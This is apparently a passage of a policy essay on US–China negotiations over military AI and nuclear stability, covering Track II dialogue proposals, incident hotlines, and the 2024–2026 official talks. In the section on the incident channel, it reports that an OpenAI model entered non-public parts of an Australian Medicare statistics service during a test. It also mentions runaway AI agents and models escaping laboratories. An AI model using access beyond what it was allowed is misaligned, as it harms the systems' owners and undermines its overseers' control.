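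The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how little time a country may have to tell a conventional strike from a nuclear one. According to Su and colleagues, India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. The distance between the United States and China usually allows more time, but American bases in Asia are much closer to China.

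An agreement that protected every network with a nuclear role would protect much of the conventional American war effort, so China would have good reason to refuse it. It would also encourage each country to put some nuclear traffic on its conventional networks to shield them. Limiting the agreement to purely nuclear networks would leave out the dual-use satellites that cause the problem.

Separating the networks would be the cleanest solution, but it would be expensive. It could also make the purely conventional satellites more attractive targets, because an attacker would be less afraid of a nuclear response.

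### Why China might keep its equalizer

A weaker military has little reason to give up the weapons that make up for its weakness. Su and colleagues point out that AI-enabled conventional weapons may appeal especially to countries with less money or less advanced technology. If Work is right about pre-emption, the PLA would lose its best chance of an early advantage by promising not to attack American networks.

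American history supports this objection. Eisenhower would have been foolish to negotiate away battlefield nuclear weapons while Soviet forces greatly outnumbered NATO's. Work and Grant explain that by the early 1970s these weapons had become a less credible threat because the Soviet nuclear arsenal was as powerful as the American one. The United States withdrew most of them only in 1991, as the Soviet threat to Western Europe was disappearing. If China behaves similarly, it will keep its offset weapons until it no longer needs them, or until they become as dangerous to China as to the United States.

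That second condition may be easier to meet. As the PLA connects its ships, aircraft and missiles, it builds the kind of network it has planned to attack. Su and colleagues describe an increasingly capable Chinese early-warning system of radars and satellites. China, too, could lose that system on the first day of a war, so it may become more interested in protecting such systems than when it had little to lose.

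If American forces depend on a few fragile links, the Pentagon can strengthen those links without waiting for an agreement with China. CNAS recommends investing in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities that improve resilience and so reduce the incentive to attack. These investments would help even if China broke an agreement. They may also help negotiations, because attacks that would achieve less are easier to give up. Resilience costs money, though, and it may lead China to develop more effective attacks.

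Other limits would leave China's asymmetric offset intact. Horowitz suggests that the United States and China might agree on human involvement in early-warning systems. He cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American nuclear attack was false. An early-warning algorithm would have to train on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones. Keeping a human in Petrov's role would not reduce China's ability to attack American networks, but it would make a mistaken nuclear response to such an attack less likely. The United States can also put stricter controls on its own systems. For high-risk uses such as cyber operations and systems close to nuclear weapons, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and testing of how people work with the software.

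McGuire regards human control of nuclear launch as a unique case and would expect China to refuse anything more ambitious. He may be too pessimistic about rules that keep drones away from nuclear forces, since both countries have bombers and radars that drones could destroy. His view is more persuasive for satellites and command networks.

### Who makes this argument

The link between seeing PLA strategy as an asymmetric offset and proposing limits on specific uses of AI is an inference. Work and Grant made the offset argument to warn that America's military advantage was shrinking, not to make the case for a treaty. Stokes, who described PLA strategy in similar terms, recommended a much broader mix of measures. *Averting AI Armageddon* begins with China's nuclear build-up and advances in AI. Its main recommendations are norms, resilience, crisis management and criteria for keeping humans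 in control, and they do not include a list of forbidden uses.

Su and colleagues come closest to such a list, but they start from dangers that nuclear-armed states share, and none of the list depends on a judgment of what the PLA wants. They apply the same reasoning to Russia, India and Pakistan. So an analyst can support their limits without accepting the offset reading, and one who does accept it may still think that China would never agree to those limits.

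In a November 2026 paper, researchers at Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, note continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its nuclear forces. They ask which measures Beijing might accept and which ones different leaders in Washington might. They think agreements may be easier to reach where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on other issues in either field. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, while concern about AI has created some diplomatic momentum. In September 2026, for instance, one American and one Chinese author discussed acceptable uses of AI in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

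Perry World House also answers the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. It argues that the relevant speed is how fast militaries can absorb AI, and they are slow. This is a good argument for rules about conduct, such as keeping drones away from nuclear bases, because the rule stays the same when the software improves. It is less convincing for rules about attacks on networks, because a military may need years to retrain its officers but only a night to update a program that searches for weak points.

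## Proposals from unofficial US–China dialogues

Some of the most specific proposals for limiting military AI come from Americans and Chinese who meet unofficially. They disagree about what each other's governments want, but people on both sides are willing to recommend the same rules. The main example is a Track II dialogue that the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank) and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held since October 2019.

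### Who meets, and why

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, worried that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race while their governments hardly discussed the subject with each other. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants, Meserole also said that one reason to start with only two countries was that useful norms on nuclear weapons had first emerged between the superpowers and then spread, and norms on AI might do the same. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled hoping for a channel of communication and some mutual understanding.

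The two teams had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, meeting in third countries and, during the pandemic, online. More than 30 people attended the Dubai round in November 2025 (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025), and more than 40 attended in Munich the following February (CISS, 2026). Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, has led the American team. The participants who speak publicly about the dialogue are mostly academics, think-tank researchers and former officials.

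The funding has come from two private sources, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Minderoo's founder, the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, wants military AI to follow the slogan "no harm to citizens", which goes well beyond anything the participants have proposed.

The meetings began with military questions, such as how AI-enabled weapons identify targets and what data their makers train them on. The agenda has since widened. In Dubai the teams ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, and discussed AI and nuclear weapons. In Munich they spent much of their time on how people might lose control of AI. Americans and Chinese can discuss terrorists or loss of control of AI more easily than how their militaries would fight each other.

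### An agenda and two glossaries

In April 2024, weeks before the first official US–China talks on AI, Kahl and Ryan Hass of Brookings suggested topics for the governments to discuss. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the two teams already agreed that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should have appropriate human oversight and comply with the laws of war, including the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters.

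Kahl and Hass wanted officials to start with ways to prevent AI from accidentally escalating a conflict. They also suggested discussing dangers that both countries face, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, or AI that helps someone release a dangerous pathogen. On deepfakes they mostly had questions. For example, if a fake video made in one country circulates in the other, which channel should the governments use to find out who made it and why? They proposed no cap on either country's military AI, and nothing on their agenda required the governments to agree about the PLA's aims.

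A more basic problem was that the teams used important words differently, so they decided to write parallel glossaries. The American experts compiled theirs in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, and the Chinese experts wrote their own. In February 2024 the teams discussed the first six terms, which included "autonomy", "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". They compared the definitions that their governments had already published instead of negotiating shared ones.

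The governments' definitions of an autonomous weapon show why this was worth doing. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human involvement. China described lethal autonomous weapons much more narrowly in a 2018 paper for a UN meeting, listing five basic features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn to do things its makers did not expect.

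A drone that searches for its own targets but has an off switch is therefore autonomous by the American definition and arguably not by the Chinese one. If both governments signed a ban on autonomous weapons, China could keep building the drone without thinking it had violated the ban. An American who knew only the Pentagon's definition would probably see the drone as proof that China had signed in bad faith.

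### Which crisis to prevent first

Officials cannot write rules for every possible accident, so they need a way to choose which ones to address. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases. Either a technical failure or a government's decision starts the crisis. A military system then acts, its action does harm, and the injured country responds. If the response also uses AI, it can set off another crisis.

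Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, suggests three ways to rank these crises:

- by risk, meaning the probability of a crisis multiplied by the harm it would do
- by volume, meaning the number of foreseeable scenarios that could lead to it
- by maturity, meaning how soon the AI involved will be ready for military use

Risk is the usual choice, but Sisson points out that nobody has an accepted method for estimating the probabilities. Risk has a further drawback in a US–China meeting, because the probability of a deliberate attack depends on what the attacker wants.

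Suppose two participants score risks by multiplying harm by annual probability. They give a cyberattack on nuclear command systems a harm score of 1,000 and a collision between uncrewed boats a harm score of 2. Both put the chance of a collision at 50% a year, for a risk score of 1. An American who suspects the PLA of planning such cyberattacks might put the chance of one at 2% a year, for a risk score of 20, and rank the cyberattack first. A Chinese colleague who is sure the PLA would never order one might say 0.05%, for a risk score of 0.5, and rank the collision first. With these invented numbers, their disagreement over which risk to rank first is again a disagreement about China's intentions.

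Counting scenarios or asking which systems are nearly ready avoids most of that argument. This may be the main advantage of both methods, though Sisson does not give it as a reason for suggesting them. But people cannot foresee every scenario, and forecasts of readiness go out of date. Sisson finds no basis for trusting any of the three methods more than the others. Sun Chenghao of CISS thinks the readiness method is probably the most practical, but wants to combine it with monitoring newer technologies that might come into use suddenly.

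In a response to Sisson, Kahl was more concerned with what the two countries could do about a crisis once they had ranked it. AI poses what Kahl calls a "double-distinguishability problem". The same hacking software may sit on civilian and military networks, and an observer can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Kahl therefore looked for steps that would be useful even without inspections. These include:

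- exchanging principles for testing military AI, without sharing the code
- giving notice of exercises that involve drone swarms or other AI-enabled systems
- requiring a human to authorize any use of weapons when the two militaries meet in peacetime
- promising never to fake the other government's official messages, and agreeing on how to verify real ones
- promising not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems

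The promise about faked messages matters because a hotline could make a crisis worse if someone used it to impersonate an American admiral.

Sun would go further than Kahl in some respects, calling for "red lines" that strictly prohibit certain uses of AI and for advance notice when either country deploys new military AI. Sun also warns that a human who supervises a weapon may only be approving what the software has already decided.

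### What Chinese participants think the United States wants

In a response to Sisson, Xiao (2025) writes much more about intent. Xiao argues that the two countries are caught in a security dilemma, a concept taken from political scientist John Herz, who described it in 1950. Washington has tightened export controls, screened investments and blacklisted Chinese companies in the name of national security. Xiao writes that China sees these actions as an attempt to contain its AI, preserve American hegemony and deny it a right to technological progress.

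Some of Xiao's colleagues describe American aims in similar terms. One is Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, who contributed to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and other members of the CISS project. Lu thinks Washington uses investment and export controls to stay a technological generation ahead, and hopes to set global standards from that position. This comes close to saying that the United States seeks dominance. The lead Lu describes also resembles the "generational gap" that Fu Wanjuan wants the PLA to open over developed countries.

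In the same collection, Sun is more hopeful and argues that both American parties see a need to talk to China about AI, and that President Trump's wish to look like a peacemaker creates an opportunity for talks.

Qi Haotian of Peking University disagrees with Xiao's diagnosis. Qi accepts that the United States and China both arm because they fear falling behind, but says the situation is "not simply a 'security dilemma'". In a pure security dilemma, both countries would be content to keep what they have, but Qi thinks both want to use AI to change things in their own favour. This is much like Glaser's view that China is probably both greedy and insecure, except that Qi applies it to both countries.

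If Xiao is right, reassurance could remove much of the problem, and Xiao wrote in 2025 that rebuilding basic trust was "the only viable path forward". On Qi's account, the two countries would go on competing even after each had convinced the other that it wasn't planning an attack. Qi still recommends hotlines and codes of conduct, because a country seeking an advantage can also want to avoid an accidental war.

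Qi's proposal for a crisis channel is unusually precise. Officials would use the channel to find out whether a dangerous event was real, whether someone had faked it, and whether it was spreading, but not to solve the crisis or settle who was to blame. They would exchange a short form with the time of the event, the systems affected, any signs of fakery, a first estimate of who was responsible, and the steps they had taken to contain it.

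### The September 2026 proposals

Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, have both taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. They published new proposals in September 2026, about two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports what each recommended.

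Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The target country might then have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack.

Jiang made three proposals. The first is a set of red lines that would forbid AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. The second is a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and the third is a dedicated military hotline for incidents involving AI.

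Sisson's rule and Jiang's red line on nuclear command systems are aimed only at attacks that a machine starts, so a general could still order the same attack. Kahl's earlier pledge would have ruled out any use of AI to interfere with these systems. In May 2026, Jiang had suggested in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the two countries explore a promise not to attack the AI inside each other's nuclear command systems. The table compares the four proposals, and its last two columns are inferences from their wording.

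| Proposal | Would it forbid an attack that AI starts by itself? | Would it forbid an AI-enabled attack that a human orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Kahl (2025): no AI interference with nuclear command systems | Yes | Yes |
| Jiang (May 2026): no attacks on AI inside nuclear command systems | Only if AI is the target | Only if AI is the target |
| Sisson (September 2026): only humans may start such attacks | Yes | No |
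| Jiang (September 2026): no autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems | Yes | No |

A weaker rule is easier to accept because each side would give up only attacks that it had never ordered, which few commanders would want. The PLA could keep its plans for crippling American networks, and the United States could keep any plan to stop a Chinese missile by hacking.

But such a rule could make the remaining accidents more dangerous. For example, if half of intrusions into nuclear networks were ordered and half were accidental, and the rule prevented nine in ten accidents but no ordered intrusions, the chance that an intrusion was deliberate would rise from 50% to about 91%. The rule could still be worth having because there would be fewer intrusions overall, but the victim of an accident would have more reason to treat it as an attack.

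Jiang's hotline would help with this problem. A government could use it to tell its rival that an intrusion was accidental or unauthorized, or that it was still investigating. Jiang is particularly worried about defensive software that responds automatically to suspicious activity, since the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A phone call would be too slow to interrupt two programs responding to each other within seconds, but it might reach leaders before they decided to escalate further. The hotline would also face Freeman's objection that Chinese officials don't answer, though Qi's short form might still get written information to them.

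Without Jiang's shared definition, both countries could promise human control and mean different things by it. For example, an officer might have ten minutes to approve 100 cyberattacks that a program has recommended, or six seconds for each. One government might call that human control because a person approved each attack, while the other might insist that the person have enough time and information to refuse. Parallel glossaries can expose such differences, but the governments would have to resolve them before they could rely on the rule.

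The dialogue has a similar problem with the term "red lines". Jiang and Sun apply it to uses of AI that governments should give up, whereas Xiao, in responding to Sisson, applies it to subjects too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate on. Someone who heard that Chinese experts supported red lines on military AI could easily overestimate what they had agreed to.

Jiang's May recommendations were broader than the September ones. They included exploring a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, setting up procedures for emergencies involving uncrewed equipment or satellites, and working together on films and other popular culture about AI and nuclear war. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals.

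### Proposing rules without agreeing on intent

Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has sustained the dialogue. David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in government, says there that officials in the two countries don't trust each other on AI, but both fear getting into a conflict without meaning to.

The participants can avoid the question of intent more easily because they rarely have to agree on a single text. The glossaries are separate, Sisson's essay appeared with three signed responses, and in September Sisson and Jiang each put forward their own ideas. Xiao could accuse Washington of containment in the same publication in which Kahl proposed peacetime rules for the two militaries, and neither had to approve what the other wrote.

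The proposals also deal mostly with events that neither government wants. An American who thinks the PLA seeks dominance and a Chinese scholar who thinks Washington wants to contain China can both oppose a cyberattack that nobody ordered. In the earlier formula, the loss from being cheated (L) is small, so such a rule makes sense even when the chance that the other side complies (p) is low. Neither Sisson nor Jiang uses this formula, but it fits their proposals.

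This approach leaves out the agreements that would be hardest to reach. The September proposals would not stop the United States from using AI to track Chinese missiles, or the PLA from ordering an attack on American satellites.

Xiao seems to have moved closer to Edelman's view. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao 2026), the Chinese version of an article for *Foreign Policy*, describes the aims of dialogue as managing shared risks, building confidence about the technology and keeping competition from causing a crisis. Xiao accepts that talking will not end the rivalry.

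Participants in other unofficial dialogues have also agreed on what to do despite disagreeing about who is to blame. In May 2026, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York organization, brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss the relationship as a whole. Thornton and Sparkman (2026), in *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization*, report that the experts differed over what caused the current tensions but saw stabilization as the most realistic near-term goal.

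A closer comparison is the US–China dialogue on strategic security run by China's Grandview Institute and Inter Mediate, a British mediation group. According to CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supports the dialogue, the third meeting discussed nuclear deterrence, the effect of AI on nuclear security, and ways to prevent a crisis. The experts generally agreed that the two countries should keep talking about strategic stability and might include the other three permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. This is much vaguer than a rule about who may start a cyberattack, but the expanded talks would include Russia, whose nuclear forces a US–China rule would not cover.

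### Do the right people hear these ideas?

People who doubt the value of Track II often say that the participants have no power. Hass has heard this both inside and outside government. CISS's May 2026 podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* also included a segment on whether such dialogues are "merely empty talk".

The most serious version of this complaint concerns distance from the PLA. CISS says it does research for Chinese ministries, and it names those of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, but not defence. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms-control department, so a proposal from CISS could plausibly reach Chinese diplomats. It is much less clear how it would reach the officers who would have to change a targeting program or answer a hotline. Qi wants Track II findings to get past "bureaucratic barriers" and into military decisions, which implies that this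 doesn't happen enough now.

Edelman replies that Track II should supply ideas, which governments can then accept or reject. Officials don't have time for what he calls "100-hour dialogues". Unofficial experts can also test an idea while letting both governments deny any connection with it. This is a fair defence of the meetings, but deniability limits what governments can learn from them. When a Chinese professor accepts a rule in Munich, US officials learn that Beijing could consider the rule, but very little about whether the PLA would follow it.

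Participants can point to one possible success. Kahl has noted with pride that the teams agreed on human control of nuclear launch before Biden and Xi endorsed it in November 2024. The timing suggests that the dialogue led to the endorsement but doesn't prove it. The NSCAI had urged the same pledge in 2021, when human control was already American policy. The dialogue could still have helped by showing American officials that Chinese experts would accept the idea, though this would be hard to prove or disprove.

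The dialogues also suffer from selection bias, because people who spend years attending meetings in Munich and Dubai to discuss restraint probably believe in it more than their colleagues at home do. Even if all 40 participants support a hotline, that is weak evidence that generals who didn't attend would support it. An American analyst therefore shouldn't raise p by much when the meetings go well. The dialogues are more useful for ruling proposals out, since the two governments are unlikely to accept a rule that even this group rejects.

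Chinese participants also have less freedom to criticize their government than Americans do. Xiao's account of American containment, for instance, is close to what Chinese officials say. It can be hard to tell whether a Chinese expert supports a red line because they believe in it or because it is already policy.

If Chinese participants stay close to the official line, their proposals are a reasonable guide to what Beijing's diplomats might accept, which is what an American negotiator wants to know. They are a worse guide to what the PLA wants from AI. On the PLA's aims, Qi repeats Xi's published goals for 2035 and the middle of the century, and reports China's statement that it does not seek an AI arms race. But Qi also writes that neither country is acting merely to preserve the status quo. That remark probably deserves more weight in judging China's aims than the passages that repeat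 official policy.

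## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, 2024 to 2026

The two governments have agreed on much less than the unofficial experts have proposed. Since 2024 they have affirmed one sentence about nuclear weapons, started an official dialogue on AI and promised to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these steps limits either country's forces or lets one side check what the other is doing.

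### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued separate statements afterwards, but announced no agreement and set no date for a second round. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The meeting was a basic confidence-building measure in which officials explained their views to each other.

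Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account quoted by Lonergan. They also called for caution and responsibility in developing military AI, without saying what either would involve.

The nuclear sentence is a narrow application limit. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the information behind that decision. An algorithm could still interpret radar signals, warn a president of incoming missiles and recommend a response, which a president with only a few minutes to decide might simply approve. The sentence also allows both countries to use AI against each other's nuclear command systems, the danger that Kahl, Sisson and Jiang later tried to address.

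According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of CISS has suggested asking other nuclear powers, including Russia, Britain and France, to join the statement, and adding detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to decide which uses to forbid.

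### A dialogue run by economic officials

Washington and Beijing then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, when they agreed to resume them during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue but gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. That aim has very little to do with what the PLA wants. It resembles denial, except that the two countries would be denying the technology to non-state actors instead of to each other.

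Concern about such models had grown in both countries since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Even so, the talks were slow to start. Bessent had predicted that they could begin within four to eight weeks, but the first session came about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had still announced few details in July.

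US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held AI talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The Americans proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that affected national security. Chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols for the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state hackers, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

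China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Linking AI to trade gives both governments a reason to keep meeting, because they want to keep their trade truce. But they have extended the truce only to 10 January 2027, and its collapse could end the AI talks too. The hotlines that Jiang and others have proposed would also need military officers to answer them, and neither Bessent nor He commands troops.

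### Two accounts of one summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The next day, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. Both descriptions are reasonable, because each government issued its own account of what it had accepted.

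The table compares these accounts. It draws on Xinhua's report, the official texts that Lonergan quotes, and a comparison in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two of the American entries come from what Bessent said in November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
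| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and jointly prevent its misuse |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Human control | Bessent expected the two sides to share ways of keeping human judgment in command | AI must stay under human control |
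| Testing models before release | Bessent expected the two sides to share methods | Not in the public summary |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI). Chinese state media continued to use "AI". The difference may only be branding, since the Trump administration uses its term for all AI, but it could still cause trouble if the two governments disagree about what the term covers. Bessent has described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's SI models. A model that escaped from a laboratory would clearly qualify, but a naval drone with faulty steering software might not.

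The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during a test. It isn't clear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an incident. No Chinese computer was involved, but a similar model might get into a Chinese hospital's network next. A low reporting threshold would require the United States to tell China regularly about its own companies' failures, while a high one might mean that China heard nothing until it had been harmed.

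Some people on the Chinese side seem to want firm rules. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, made suggestions for the next round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed defining a "major risk" and deciding which incidents each country must report, how fast, and what should follow if it doesn't. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations had told the account that time was short in September and that the governments planned to take up specifics in November.

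That last idea would add a penalty to an otherwise voluntary confidence-building measure, and it goes beyond anything in the American account. It might also suit Beijing, because the best-known recent incidents involved American models, so China would probably receive more reports than it sent at first.

### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks.

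Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not defined "minimum" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Five days later, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the next round as due in November.

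Officials may have met quietly or postponed the talks. Either government might also count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, which would technically satisfy the American promise of one by November. So far there is no sign of agreed reporting thresholds or a working channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

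Any explanation of the slow progress should consider American actions as well as Chinese motives. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. He had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

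Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same day for a three-way summit. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has long refused to join three-way negotiations on cutting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. A dialogue on nuclear risks requires less of Beijing and would be an obvious place to try Sun's idea of bringing Russia into the statement on human control.

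The three leaders also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces this sentence to a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022, and 52 days later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. This is a discouraging precedent for the sentence about human control, which is just as easy to affirm. But in 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed an agreement that set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals. The AI channel would be a more serious commitment if it also had an office and staff.

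### Declarations with more signatories

The United States has had more success with friendly states than with China. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, under which governments should test their military AI, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China had not. The declaration resembles the code of conduct on Horowitz and Scharre's list of confidence-building measures, and it is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

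An early version of the declaration, from February 2023, included human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed from that November did not. The Lima statement went further than the declaration on this point, although it involved only two countries.

In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 signed its declaration on responsible use, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The United States had endorsed the documents from the first two summits in the series, while China had endorsed only the first.

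Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that weapons should always stay under human control and that countries should give up their obsession with absolute military advantage. Li also said China would pursue intelligentization while avoiding an arms race. Beijing can endorse human control in a speech and still refuse a document on responsible use, which is a good reason to treat the speeches with caution.

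Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper *Beijing Daily*, offered several explanations for China's refusal. The vagueness of the principles is one of the less convincing ones, since Xi accepted the Lima sentence, which was also vague. A more convincing one is that China is catching up in military AI and wants to keep its freedom to develop and deploy it. This supports the parity reading, though it gives little reason to expect restraint in the near term. Jin thought the United States had refused in order to protect its lead. If Jin is right about both countries, the United States will reject any limits that would let China catch up, and China will not accept limits until it has caught up.

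Jin also mentioned the difficulty of verification. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has argued that China would not accept reviews of its technology under rules written by the United States alone. Cai would accept a mutual exchange of incident reports and methods for testing models. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods might therefore be acceptable, but neither government would learn from it what was running on the other's military computers.

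### What evidence of compliance exists

Almost no public evidence shows whether either country is keeping its promise on nuclear weapons. Neither has had to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon since Lima, and outsiders can't inspect the software that would advise their leaders. Su and colleagues think no autonomous nuclear weapon system is in operation yet, and *PLA Daily* increasingly insists that human commanders keep final authority over operations that use AI. This indirect evidence is consistent with compliance, but it is also what one would expect if the promise had changed nothing.

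The promises about talks are easier to check. The two governments started the dialogue they announced in Beijing, but more than two months after the latest date Bessent had predicted. It is unclear whether they met the November deadline. If the channel starts working, its first routine messages will be better evidence of cooperation than another affirmation of human control, because sending them will require an official to admit that something went wrong.

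### Opposite lessons from the same talks

McGuire regards the Geneva meeting as proof that Beijing used safety talks to seek American technology. *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the same meeting with producing the nuclear statement six months later. Both interpretations go somewhat beyond the evidence. The Chinese delegation complained about export controls, but a government that felt threatened by those controls would have complained whether or not it cared about safety. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may also have contributed to the nuclear statement.

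Analysts can also infer little about China's motives from this evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks China is equally likely to be mainly seeking security or seeking expansion. A security-seeking China might have a 95% chance of affirming human control, and an expansionist one 90%, because the promise requires so little of either. Xi's affirmation would then raise the analyst's estimate that China seeks security from 50% to only about 51%. If a security-seeking China had a 90% chance of complaining in Geneva and an expansionist one 95%, the complaint would bring the estimate back to 50%. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones would give a similar result.

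People who favour narrow agreements don't need to settle what China's motives are. Xiao, for example, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and would start with joint exercises, shared terminology and incident reporting. For this approach, it's enough that Xi affirmed the sentence on nuclear weapons. But McGuire's objection still applies, because this was the easiest case available.

Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, gives a different reason to keep talking. She argues in Chow's article that talks help the United States see how China's AI is progressing and where it is vulnerable, perhaps in ways Washington could exploit. That would make the talks worthwhile even if China is acting in bad faith. But a Chinese official who read her remarks would have good reason to say less at the next meeting.

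The 2026 talks are a better test of McGuire's interpretation than Geneva was. In September, China agreed to a dialogue even though chip controls were off the agenda, as McGuire had recommended. This counts against the idea that Beijing will discuss AI safety only to get technology, but it is weaker evidence because the wider trade round offered China other things it wanted. The November exchange could be more revealing. McGuire's interpretation would look weaker if Chinese officials held the exchange despite the new chip restrictions, and stronger if they cancelled it because of them.

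## How far readings of intent explain the proposals

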